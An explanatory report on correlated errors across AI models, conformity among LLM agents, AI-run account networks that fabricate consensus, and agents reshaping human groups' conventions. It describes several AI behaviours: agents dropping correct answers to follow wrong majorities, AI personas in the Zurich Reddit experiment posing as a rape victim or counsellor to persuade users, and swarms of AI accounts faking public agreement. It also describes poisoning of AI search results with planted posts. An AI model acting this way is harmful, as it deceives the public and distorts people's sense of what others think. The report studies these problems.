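Models from the same developer or with the same architecture share more errors. On the leaderboard with 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed.

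Using models from different companies therefore reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, which suggests that shared errors depend more on similarity in ability than on who developed the models.

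Leading models' errors are probably correlated because their training text overlaps and their training methods are similar. The evidence for this is indirect, since details of the leading commercial models are often unavailable for researchers to compare. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by further training small models on human preferences. The models' error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training does not by itself explain the high correlation among leading models.

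Averaging many answers from the same model removes random scatter but leaves the model's average error on the question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The errors in one model's repeated estimates scattered almost independently around that model's average error. Other models largely shared this average error, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 once extreme questions had less weight. On a yes-or-no question, repetition can make a wrong answer more likely. If a model answers a particular question correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right only 32 per cent of the time.

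### People count repeated evidence more than once

People often miss such overlap even when someone explains it to them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and three averages, which combined A's estimate with B's, C's, and D's in turn. The second group could work out the original estimates from the averages, so both groups had the same information. Before starting, everyone had to pass a quiz on how the numbers were produced.

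In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these numbers gives 9.88, because A's high estimate is counted several times. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed in the predicted direction in nine of ten rounds.

Most people in the second group either corrected for the overlap fully or ignored it. Tripling the payment made them spend longer on the task without reducing the error. The error almost disappeared when the task was simplified to two computers and one average. It also shrank sharply when the same people worked with both the overlapping and the independent versions, which drew their attention to the difference. This suggests that a note that three assistants relied on the same report could help, although Enke and Zimmermann did not test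 AI advisers.

Trained professionals also seem to count shared evidence twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. In the statistical model that best fitted their judgements, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image.

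### Agents that follow other agents

If AI agents see each other's answers before a person does, their agreement may simply reflect conformity. In the usual test, which resembles Asch's experiments, a model answers a question and then sees other agents give a wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that 12 open-weight models facing a unanimous wrong answer from seven agents adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time, and 6.7 per cent when prompted to reason first. Arbitrary group labels changed this rate. Without the reasoning prompt, models assigned to a "blue" group followed a wrong blue majority 16.4 per cent of the time and a wrong green majority 4.2 per cent.

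Other tests find much more conformity. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that 23 open-weight models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions and on 71 per cent of questions that required recalling a fact unaided. Correct peers also helped models fix their mistakes, but measures that make models resist wrong peers tend to make them less open to correct ones. Whether conformity helps or harms therefore depends on how often the majority is right.

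*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of language models with human groups and finds that the models follow their peers more closely when revising their answers. This improved the group's result when the majority had a better answer, but could quickly lose the best answer when the majority had a worse one. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 2,500 simulated debates on contentious topics, in which initially neutral agents tended to drift towards the larger or more capable side.

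A person may see only one agent's conclusion and never learn how many others influenced it. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave a representative agent the opinions of five others and varied how many they instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such agents, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. The models were older and the misleading agents were adversarial, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary use.

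*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models that gave in to a majority still represented internally the intermediate fact behind their original answer. A user who sees only the final answers can't tell that these models had disagreed. Recording each agent's answer before the agents exchange views would preserve the disagreement.

### Five brands with one source, or one model with five

If five assistants from different companies repeat a claim from the same web page and the page is wrong, all five are wrong, however different their models are. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, for example, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that did not exist anywhere on the web and posted about it on public platforms. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search services cited the posts.

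This was an easy case, because no other pages competed with theirs. On ordinary questions, only about a fifth of the sites in two services' combined top-20 lists appeared in both, on average. Exposure to a shared source can also be very uneven. *GEOHunter* (2026) traces a network of promotional pages aimed at AI assistants. In a pilot test, by the broadest count, the network accounted for 38 per cent of the retrievable pages cited by Baidu's assistant but 5 per cent of those cited by DeepSeek's. The overlap between the same two assistants can therefore be high on one question and low on another, which a single average correlation would not show.

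Five answers from one model, each based on a separate inspection of a house, can be more reliable than answers from five different models that all rely on the same inspection. Much of the possible error comes from the inspections, and errors in separate inspections can be independent. If any one report is misleading a fifth of the time, five different models that faithfully repeat the same report are right 80 per cent of the time. One model that faithfully reads five independent reports gives a majority answer that is right 94 per cent of the time. Even if the model has a blind spot that makes all five answers wrong on one question in twenty, the majority answer is still right almost 90 per cent of the time.

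The numbers are invented, and a model with a larger blind spot would lose its advantage. But they illustrate why the number of brands that agree is a poor measure of the number of separate sources. Someone comparing answers would learn more by asking which sources each one relied on and whether those sources had a common origin.

### When uniform advice is the best advice

This reasoning may seem to penalise AI systems for being right. If five assistants all warn against mixing bleach and ammonia, they agree because the warning is correct, and replacing one with a less reliable assistant for variety would make the advice worse.

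The measurements partly support this objection. On their main dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that the majority verdict of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3 per cent of the time, although the three were worth only 1.4 independent sources. A mixed panel of eleven leading and open-weight judges was worth 3.8 sources but was right 91.5 per cent of the time. On a second dataset, where the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3 to 68 per cent. Both gaps are small, at about seven pairs out of 400 and ten out of 300, but they fit the idea that accuracy matters more than variety until the advisers are about equally good.

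A single strong model can also beat a panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The researchers used an answer key to identify the best model. A person without one may not know which model to trust, and a panel then offers some protection against picking a bad one.

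It can be sensible to follow advice that several AI systems agree on, even when their agreement adds little confidence. If one assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, its advice may be the best available. But if a second assistant makes nearly the same errors, its agreement gives little reason to raise confidence in that advice from 90 per cent to 99.

When many people or organisations rely on a few similar models, the same mistakes can also affect them all. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. Random ranking is an extreme comparison, because all the firms had the same job description and sensible recruiters would also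 tend to reject the same unsuitable people. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work in which similar rankings benefit applicants on average, since those who receive offers have more firms to choose from. Suitable applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way have the most to lose, because applying to another firm is unlikely to change the result.

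## One operator speaking through many AI accounts

Fabricated consensus is the appearance of wide agreement that an operator creates through accounts that it controls but readers take for separate people. An operator who posts under fifty names misleads readers on purpose, whereas five assistants that repeat one web page can mislead a reader about the number of separate sources without anyone intending it.

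An operator with many accounts can mislead readers even if every post is accurate. If a property developer invents fifty residents who praise a planned bus lane, everything they post about journey times could be true, but they give the false impression that fifty residents want the lane. By the formula for the effective number of sources, fifty accounts that always err together count as one source. Even one is too many if the developer would have posted the same praise however bad the plan was, because then the number of posts gives no information about the plan. A reader can still consider the arguments, but has no reason to give them more weight because fifty accounts posted them.

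### Spam, campaigning and honest help from AI

Spam is unwanted bulk posting, usually for clicks or money, and it doesn't have to make it look as if many people agree. A thousand identical adverts for a slimming pill don't suggest that a thousand people recommend it, as a thousand positive reviews from invented customers would.

Some groups of AI accounts are hard to classify as either spam or fabricated consensus. In April 2026 the *New York Times* counted at least 304 TikTok accounts on which AI-generated influencers attacked the "radical left" and promoted "America First" messages, as The Decoder reported in *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Some had more than 35,000 followers, and Donald Trump shared content from one of the avatars. TikTok called the accounts spam. That label fits if many unconnected people each ran a few avatars to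 earn money from views, but the accounts were fabricated consensus if one operator ran them all to make a movement look larger. The videos could be identical in both cases, so their content cannot show which it was.

Open campaigning differs because the audience knows who is speaking. The Standard (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million in the US midterm campaign. One showed a Republican candidate cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Such an advert may deceive people about an event, but a viewer who knows a campaign paid for it will count it as one campaign's message, however often it runs.

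Many sincere people also post with AI help. Someone who isn't fluent in a forum's language might ask an assistant to phrase an opinion she already holds. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) put such tools in a grey area. They think the tools could help more people take part in civic life if users disclose them and do not impersonate anyone.

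Suppose a thousand supporters of the bus lane each ask their own assistant to write a post, and the posts come out similar because the assistants share a model. This is not fabricated consensus, because a thousand people do support the lane and each of them decided to say so, but to a reader it looks much like the developer's scheme. Readers would be right to conclude that the lane has a thousand supporters, but wrong to conclude that a thousand people arrived separately at the same argument, since the argument came from one model.

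Small changes can turn the volunteers' campaign into fabricated consensus. If an organiser gives them a prompt to paste in, the campaign resembles the form letters that interest groups ask members to send to legislators, and the headcount is still correct. If the volunteers hand over their accounts and the organiser's software posts opinions they never read, the organiser controls what the accounts say, and the names are evidence only that a thousand people once signed up. If each volunteer's assistant posts under ten invented names, readers see ten thousand supporters where there are a thousand. The consensus is genuine if each account stands for a different person who holds the view and chose to express it, whoever wrote the words. Detection is difficult partly because software that looks for suspiciously similar posts could also flag sincere volunteers.

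### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI will make fabricated consensus cheaper and more convincing. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. This definition excludes a thousand accounts that only repeat one slogan.

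Fake engagement is cheap. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, spent €252 in a test with sponsored posts on five platforms and got 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 inauthentic comments. But cheap comments tend to be repetitive, and platforms have relied on that repetition to find them. Varied, believable comments used to require paid staff. A language model can give each account its own history, opinions and style, so one operator could maintain thousands of personas that don't look alike.

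The accounts can also adapt together. If one persona's framing of an issue attracts sympathetic replies, the others can adopt it in their own words. Schroeder and colleagues expect this trial and error to be much faster than it would be with human staff. But the gain in persuasion may be smaller than the gain in speed, because likes and replies measure engagement, which is a poor guide to whether anyone changed their mind. Tailoring arguments to individuals also added little persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

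By adapting over months, the accounts could infiltrate communities. A persona that has chatted about tomatoes on a gardening forum since spring will probably seem more credible in a dispute over water rationing than an account that appeared that week. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could identify receptive communities, adopt their slang and concerns, and stay long enough to change what members regard as normal. Human operators can do this too, but maintaining each persona for that long is expensive because it takes up someone's working hours.

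The last premise is that readers infer what other people think from the agreement they see. Schroeder and colleagues hold that people update their opinions according to peer norms more than evidence, so agreement among seemingly independent accounts can move them even if it adds no new argument. Experiments on conformity support part of this. Deutsch and Gerard's students sometimes followed a majority that existed only as light signals, and Song and colleagues' participants felt pressure to agree with agents they knew to be software. People may give less weight to agreement among agents that seem to run on one system, but forum readers would not do so if the accounts looked independent.

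In Asch's experiments, the pressure to conform peaked at three voices and weakened when one person dissented. Real users usually supply that dissent in an open discussion, so fifty fake accounts in one thread may have little more effect than three. A large swarm would gain more by placing two or three agreeing voices in each of thousands of threads.

Schroeder and colleagues infer that a swarm could spread one claim through groups that otherwise disagree, so that it appears to have support across political divides. They also think swarms could harass politicians or journalists until they withdraw from public life, while making the abuse look spontaneous. Swarms could also fill the web with invented discussion for AI systems to absorb, and several assistants might then give the same answer because they had learned from the same fabricated material. Operators linked to Russia already seem to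 be trying this. The "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit, which suggests that the articles are meant for the programs that collect training data.

Schroeder and colleagues expect these pathways to depend on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. Their proposed remedies, such as monitoring for coordinated accounts, focus on who controls accounts rather than whether posts are true. One of them, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, described early warning signs in *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a University of British Columbia article which also says that full-scale swarms remain theoretical. The field evidence therefore relates to parts of the argument, but no documented case combines them all.

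### The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

The University of Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView is the best evidence on whether AI personas can pass as people in a real community. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used multiple accounts to post AI-written comments in 1,061 discussions, reviewing each comment before posting it.

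*META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum, lists some of the identities the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second language model had used the posting history of the person who posted the opinion to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The moderators objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values, which the ethics commission had authorised, to personalised ones without consulting the commission.

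In the draft results, 18 per cent of personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17 per cent of those that ignored the reader's personal details. Personalisation seems to have added little, as in the later laboratory experiments. Human commenters earned a delta about 3 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

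The gap between AI and human comments is large, but it probably overstates how much AI changes firm opinions, because people come to ChangeMyView to have their views challenged. The researchers also discarded discussions whose posts were later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061, and persuasion may have been more common in those that remained. Users award a delta when they find a comment convincing, but the change of view may not last.

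The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of visible agreement. One operator had many accounts but did not intend them to form a crowd, and the researchers scored comments one at a time. The results therefore measure how persuasive a disguised account can be, but they cannot show whether three that support one another persuade better than one.

The Reddit experiment shows how hard it is for users to recognise AI personas. The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", as Live Science reported in *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Reddit's automated spam filters did eventually hide 21 of the team's 34 accounts from other users, according to a 404 Media story that Administrata reposted as *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters may have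 reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote, so this does not show that they could recognise AI text.

The university's ethics commission had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended informing participants as far as possible, the broadcaster Swissinfo reported. The commission later gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university declined to oppose publication because it judged the risks minimal and the insights important, but the researchers decided not to publish. An ethical version would be hard to run, because telling readers which comments come from AI removes the disguise the researchers wanted to study. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing persuasiveness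 on a downloaded copy of the forum, but this cannot show how a live community responds.

### Fake accounts in the 2026 US midterms

Cyabra, a company that monitors social media for manipulation, studied six campaigns for governor or senator in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio. It examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X between 31 August and 19 October 2026. It classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated and linked roughly one post in nine to inauthentic activity, according to a *New York Times* story that UA.News summarised in *2026 U.S. Elections*. One Kansas account, created in April or later, had published nearly 11,000 posts, sometimes fifty in a day and often several at the same moment.

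The fake accounts drew only 0.2 per cent of views on X. If they wrote one in nine posts there, as they did across the four platforms, their average post drew about a sixtieth as many views as an average genuine one. Cyabra did not find where the networks came from, and it had no evidence that they changed any votes.

The figure of one in nine needs care, partly because Cyabra sells systems that detect disinformation and benefits commercially when the problem looks large. However, it also published the view figures that make the problem look small. Its classifications rest on indicators such as account age, repeated talking points and simultaneous posting. Outsiders cannot easily verify them because the operators have not come forward. Keith Noble, a Cyabra vice-president, pointed out that real people ran some of the fake profiles while pretending to be someone else. The count therefore covers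 fake accounts of every kind, and the share run by language models is unknown.

Signs of coordination among accounts don't prove that they are fabricating a consensus. In Georgia's race for governor, Cyabra judged that one in four replies to the two candidates came from inauthentic accounts. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, as WSB-TV reported in *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). But the accounts attacked both candidates, and Cyabra could not establish who ran them or why. Attacks on both sides don't make one opinion look popular. They could come from two rival operators, each fabricating support for its own side, or from one operator that wants to make voters angrier. Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, told the station that creating division and uncertainty can be enough for such operations.

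The low share of views also covers only a period that ended two weeks before the vote. Cyabra's *How Fake Results Outran the Count on Election Day* reported that inauthentic activity on X peaked on Election Day, when invented results for Michigan and Ohio drew 3.4 million views. A false result can do harm even if no other accounts appear to agree with it, by persuading people that the race is over or, later, that somebody changed the count.

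### How Russian operations gained attention

Several Russian operations ran during the same campaign, and they show that fake accounts may accomplish little on their own. In October, a month-old X account with few followers posted two fabricated videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian group, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Fifteen accounts immediately shared the post, and Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, flagged them as bots. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the two videos reached roughly 857,000 views within a day.

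The sequence suggests that the large accounts supplied most of the audience, although KPBS gives no breakdown of the views. Linvill says that Russian operations increasingly pay influencers to spread such claims. The influencers are real people with real followers, so they fit the definition of fabricated consensus only loosely. But when they are paid to repeat a script, the buyer decides what their accounts say, and followers who hear the same claim from three of them may mistake one buyer for three sources.

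Another Russian operation, Matryoshka, appears to have faked its audience. Bloomberg analysed 130 videos and fake newspaper pages that Matryoshka published between 10 September and 9 October. One clip accusing Senator Amy Klobuchar of taking suspicious donations had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Views on such posts could climb to 200,000 within an hour and then stop, a pattern that researchers consider artificial, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. Most of the fakes did not spread widely, according to *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, an account of the same analysis by the Moldovan outlet Deschide.md. Inflated view counts create a small false consensus by suggesting that thousands of people found a clip worth watching.

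A third operation, Doppelgänger, posted about declining American support for Israel. The founder of the research company Alethea said that none of its inauthentic posts drew many views or interactions, according to InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026). She thought, however, that the number of posts and comments meant the messages had probably reached some people. X announced on 14 October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to operations by Iran, Russia and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ran round-the-clock centres before the vote to look for attempts to use their tools for disinformation.

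Coordinated posting does not need language models. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found in *Four general elections, four information battlegrounds* that AI had only a minor direct role in shaping narratives in Bulgaria's 2026 campaign. Investigators there still detected nearly 49,000 posts across 42 coordinated Telegram channels.

### Low exposure, perceived norms and lost trust

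Sceptics argue that most people never see these accounts and that the few who do have already made up their minds. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the best-known example, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The Cyabra figures and the weak engagement with Doppelgänger and Matryoshka also support this view. Someone who has voted for one party for twenty years is unlikely to switch because of a stranger's reply on X. The chatbot experiments found large effects, but their participants were paid to argue with a model for several minutes, while readers spend a few seconds on a fake comment.

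Schroeder and colleagues answer that the 2016 operation depended on human labour, which limited how much it could post and how quickly it could adjust, and that AI would remove those limits. The forecast is reasonable, but the 2026 operations had access to cheap AI and most still struggled for attention. Automating the writing does not get people to read it. To support their forecast, Schroeder and colleagues would need a case in which adaptive accounts earned a large audience of their own, and neither the Reddit experiment nor the midterms provided one.

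Their other reply is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on persuading anyone about a candidate. People may change what they say or do because of what they believe others think. A resident who sees mostly hostile replies to a proposal may conclude that the neighbourhood opposes it and stay quiet at a meeting. Total views on a platform are the wrong measure of this effect, because a small number of fake accounts can dominate one reply section, as they may have done in Georgia.

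Politicians read replies too. A study of Ohio's 2022 elections found that bots influenced what candidates posted about, according to WYSU's *Study* (2026), a public-radio report. If a candidate's staff treat replies as a sample of public opinion, fake accounts can change the campaign that every voter sees, including people who never read a reply. Comparing voters who saw the fake posts with voters who did not would miss this indirect effect, which is one of several reasons why an effect on votes is hard to measure.

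Fake accounts can also crowd out discussion. EDMO examined comments on 19 TikTok live sessions that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán held between 18 and 29 March 2026, shortly before Hungary's election. Identical comments appeared hundreds or thousands of times within one broadcast, and EDMO concluded that the aim was "not to persuade, but to displace". Viewers may well have recognised the repetition as artificial, but they would still have had trouble finding a genuine comment among the copies.

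There is still little evidence that these accounts distort people's sense of public opinion. Cyabra counted posts and views but did not ask readers what they thought their neighbours believed. The study of group norms described earlier measured how much pressure participants felt, but in a simulated chat where they knew the other members were chatbots. Asking users of heavily targeted forums to estimate local opinion, then comparing their estimates with a proper poll, would test the claim more directly than another count of fake accounts.

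Fake posts could erode trust even if nobody believes them. After the Zurich experiment, Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert asked of ChangeMyView's users, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" Her comments appear in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), where one reader wrote that they would be impossible to persuade online if AI comments became widespread. These are predictions and reactions from people who had just learned of a deception, not measurements of whether participation fell.

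Readers are sensible to discount unknown accounts when many of them may be fake, and doing so gives them some protection against fabricated consensus. But they then also discount the thousand volunteers who support the bus lane. Schroeder and colleagues expect attention to shift towards celebrities, officials and large brands, whose identities are easier to confirm, while ordinary people find it harder to be heard. They also expect users to dismiss genuine opponents as bots. As a possible benefit, they suggest that people might rely more on professional journalism.

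Publicity about fake accounts can add to the distrust. A headline reporting that one post in nine is inauthentic may reach many more voters than the posts did, and readers may remember that figure but not that the posts received only 0.2 per cent of views. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because it can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. But keeping such operations secret would leave people unable to protect themselves.

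## Agents as members of human groups

Agents can also change a group by taking part in it, even when nobody is trying to mislead or persuade anyone. Suppose a residents' committee has always said "the school lane", but several members use AI assistants that write "the priority corridor" in their emails. A member who wants a quick reply will tend to use whichever term the others use. After a few months the whole committee may be saying "the priority corridor", although no one argued for the change.

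Social scientists call a shared practice of this kind a convention. People follow it because others do, and a different one would usually have worked as well. Conventions can still affect a decision. "School lane" sounds like a safety measure and "priority corridor" sounds like a transport scheme, so the choice of term may affect what members think they are voting on.

### Describing a shape together

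Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested how agents affect the way groups form conventions. The 24 members of each group all saw the same tangram, an ambiguous figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and each member wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. Higher scores earned the human members more money.

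The researchers replaced 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 of the 24 members with language-model agents. They told the agents to earn as many points as possible and did not give them a description to promote. The humans, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that a partner might be an AI but did not know how many agents there were. Consensus strength is the average similarity between all pairs of members' sentences in the last round, with 1 meaning identical sentences.

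| Share of agents | Agents and humans | Consensus strength | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 3 and 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 8 and 16 | 0.53 | Humans |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | Humans |
| 75% | 18 and 6 | 0.73 | Humans |

Chen and colleagues interpret this as three regimes. When there are only a few agents, they adapt to the humans and help them converge. With a moderate share of agents, the group is left with two competing ways of describing the figure. With a large share, the group agrees again, but on the agents' way of describing it.

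The high score for groups that are 75 per cent agents is weak evidence of agreement among the humans, because it averages over every pair of members. In a group of 18 agents and 6 humans, 153 of the 276 pairs are two agents and only 15 are two humans. More than half of the score therefore measures how much copies of one model resemble each other.

The content of the descriptions changed much more than the score. The researchers used another language model to rate sentences from the last five rounds of the 12.5 per cent and 75 per cent groups on a scale from 0 to 1. From the first group to the second, the rating for real-world analogies fell from 0.80 to 0.05, for treating the figure as a whole from 0.69 to 0.35, and for describing it as doing something, such as sitting, from 0.39 to zero. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the first group, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical"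 in the second. Both groups had agreed, but someone joining later would probably find a sitting rabbit easier to remember than a list of shapes.

Chen and colleagues also traced whether the lasting vocabulary came from agents or humans. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7 per cent on a measure that adjusts for the number of agents, so that 50 per cent means equal influence per head. The agents' influence on vocabulary per head was therefore only moderately greater than the humans'. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the agents' contribution to the final words, but it is not the raw proportion of words that came from agents. On a similar measure for ideas, which groups descriptions by meaning, agents scored 100 per cent when they made up three-quarters of the group.

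### How similar, stable agents can shift a group

The proposed mechanism starts in the first round, before anyone has interacted. The agents' sentences in that round were much more alike than the humans', because copies of one model tend to produce similar text. One human might see a rabbit and another a kneeling person, while most of the agents listed triangles.

The agents changed little. Over the first 20 rounds, humans moved towards their partners' wording more than agents did. Both became more stable later, but the humans' behaviour changed more between the two halves of the game.

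Because pairing is random, the number of agents determines how often humans meet them. In a group with 18 agents, a human meets an agent in about 78 per cent of rounds and usually reads a geometric description. Repeating "rabbit" in those rounds earns a low score and listing triangles earns a high one, so humans have a reason to switch even if no agent argues for triangles. With three agents, each agent meets a human in about 91 per cent of rounds, but a human meets an agent in only about 13 per cent. With eight agents, a human meets one roughly every third round, which may be often enough to disturb the humans' wording but too rarely to replace it.

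Three further groups, each with eight agents and 16 humans, tested this account. In one, the prompt told agents to imitate their partners. Consensus did not change reliably, but the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words fell from 0.60 to 0.34. In another, the prompt told agents to keep their own wording. These agents hardly adapted and had more effect on what the group's descriptions were about, with the ratio rising to 1.30, but consensus fell by 9.6 per cent.

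The last group used a smaller version of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL. Consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73, close to the scores of the groups with no agents or only three. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's failure to keep its wording consistent between rounds, which let the humans converge among themselves. If so, a more capable model can disrupt a group's agreement more than a weaker one because it words things more consistently.

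### Adopting wording that people did not like

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds. For each round, they guessed whether their partner had been a human or an AI and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Overall, they were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt wording they believed came from an AI. They were more willing to adopt wording that was close to the group's average.

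In the group with 18 agents, the pattern reversed. People there were 0.88 points more willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI than wording they attributed to a human. They also agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that the humans conformed to expressions that had become central in the group without endorsing them.

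The payments could explain much of this. Players earned money by matching, and in that group the best way to match was to write like an agent, whatever they thought of the result. This resembles compliance as Moscovici described it, although the pressure came from a payoff rather than fear of rejection. The reversal is also based on six people, who gave at most 54 ratings in total.

### One group at each share

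Chen's team recruited 127 people for eight conditions. The five main conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 humans. Agents brought the total in each to 24, so the team ran one group at each share of agents.

Members of a group influence each other's sentences, so a group of 24 provides only one observation of how groups turn out. If someone happens to write "sitting rabbit" early on, the group may converge faster than one that splits between a rabbit and a swan, whatever the number of agents. There was only one all-human group, so nobody can tell whether another would also have scored 0.70 or would have scored 0.55. The published significance tests do not solve this, because they compare members or sentences within these few groups. Every group also described the same figure.

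The three regimes are therefore a hypothesis, and the exact shares at which they begin and end deserve little weight. The tests of persistence and of the weaker model have the same problem, since each compares only two groups.

Some parts of the account are better supported. Agents' sentences were already alike in the first round, before members could influence each other, and this held across the groups. The shift towards geometry is very large, and an independent experiment with another company's model found the same difference in style. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs took turns describing tangrams so that the partner could pick the right one from a grid. Analogies made up 68 per cent of descriptions in human pairs and 5 per cent in pairs of GPT-5 agents.

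Human pairs improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct over five blocks of play, and AI pairs improved from 56 to 99 per cent by the fourth. Mixed pairs of one human and one AI started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70. When Jones and colleagues prompted the AI to use short analogies, its messages became as short as the humans', but mixed pairs remained less accurate. This supports the idea that humans and agents can each settle on conventions among themselves and still have trouble sharing one. The experiment used only pairs, so it does not show that agents take over a group when they make up a larger share of it.

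### Conventions among agents alone

Agents can form conventions without humans. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random from groups of 24. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. Each agent's prompt contained its last five rounds and did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about round 15, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

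Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference on their first choice. Given only Q and M, the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first turn. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. But its response to two mismatches in a row depended on which letter had come first, and by the third turn it chose M about 56 per cent of the time. That small lean, which a test of single agents' first choices would have missed, then grew because as more agents chose M, more of them matched on M and repeated it.

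Larger groups make such leanings more decisive. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely four models were to choose each word in pairs such as "her" and "his". They then used these probabilities to simulate groups. Groups built on two of the models settled on "her" and groups built on the other two on "his", although single agents of all four leaned almost equally. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

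Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested whether a committed minority of agents, programmed to use the rival letter every time, could overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent to a 67 per cent majority, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Laboratory experiments with humans had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a case with newer models in which six committed agents out of 24 completely replaced a convention after 162 interactions.

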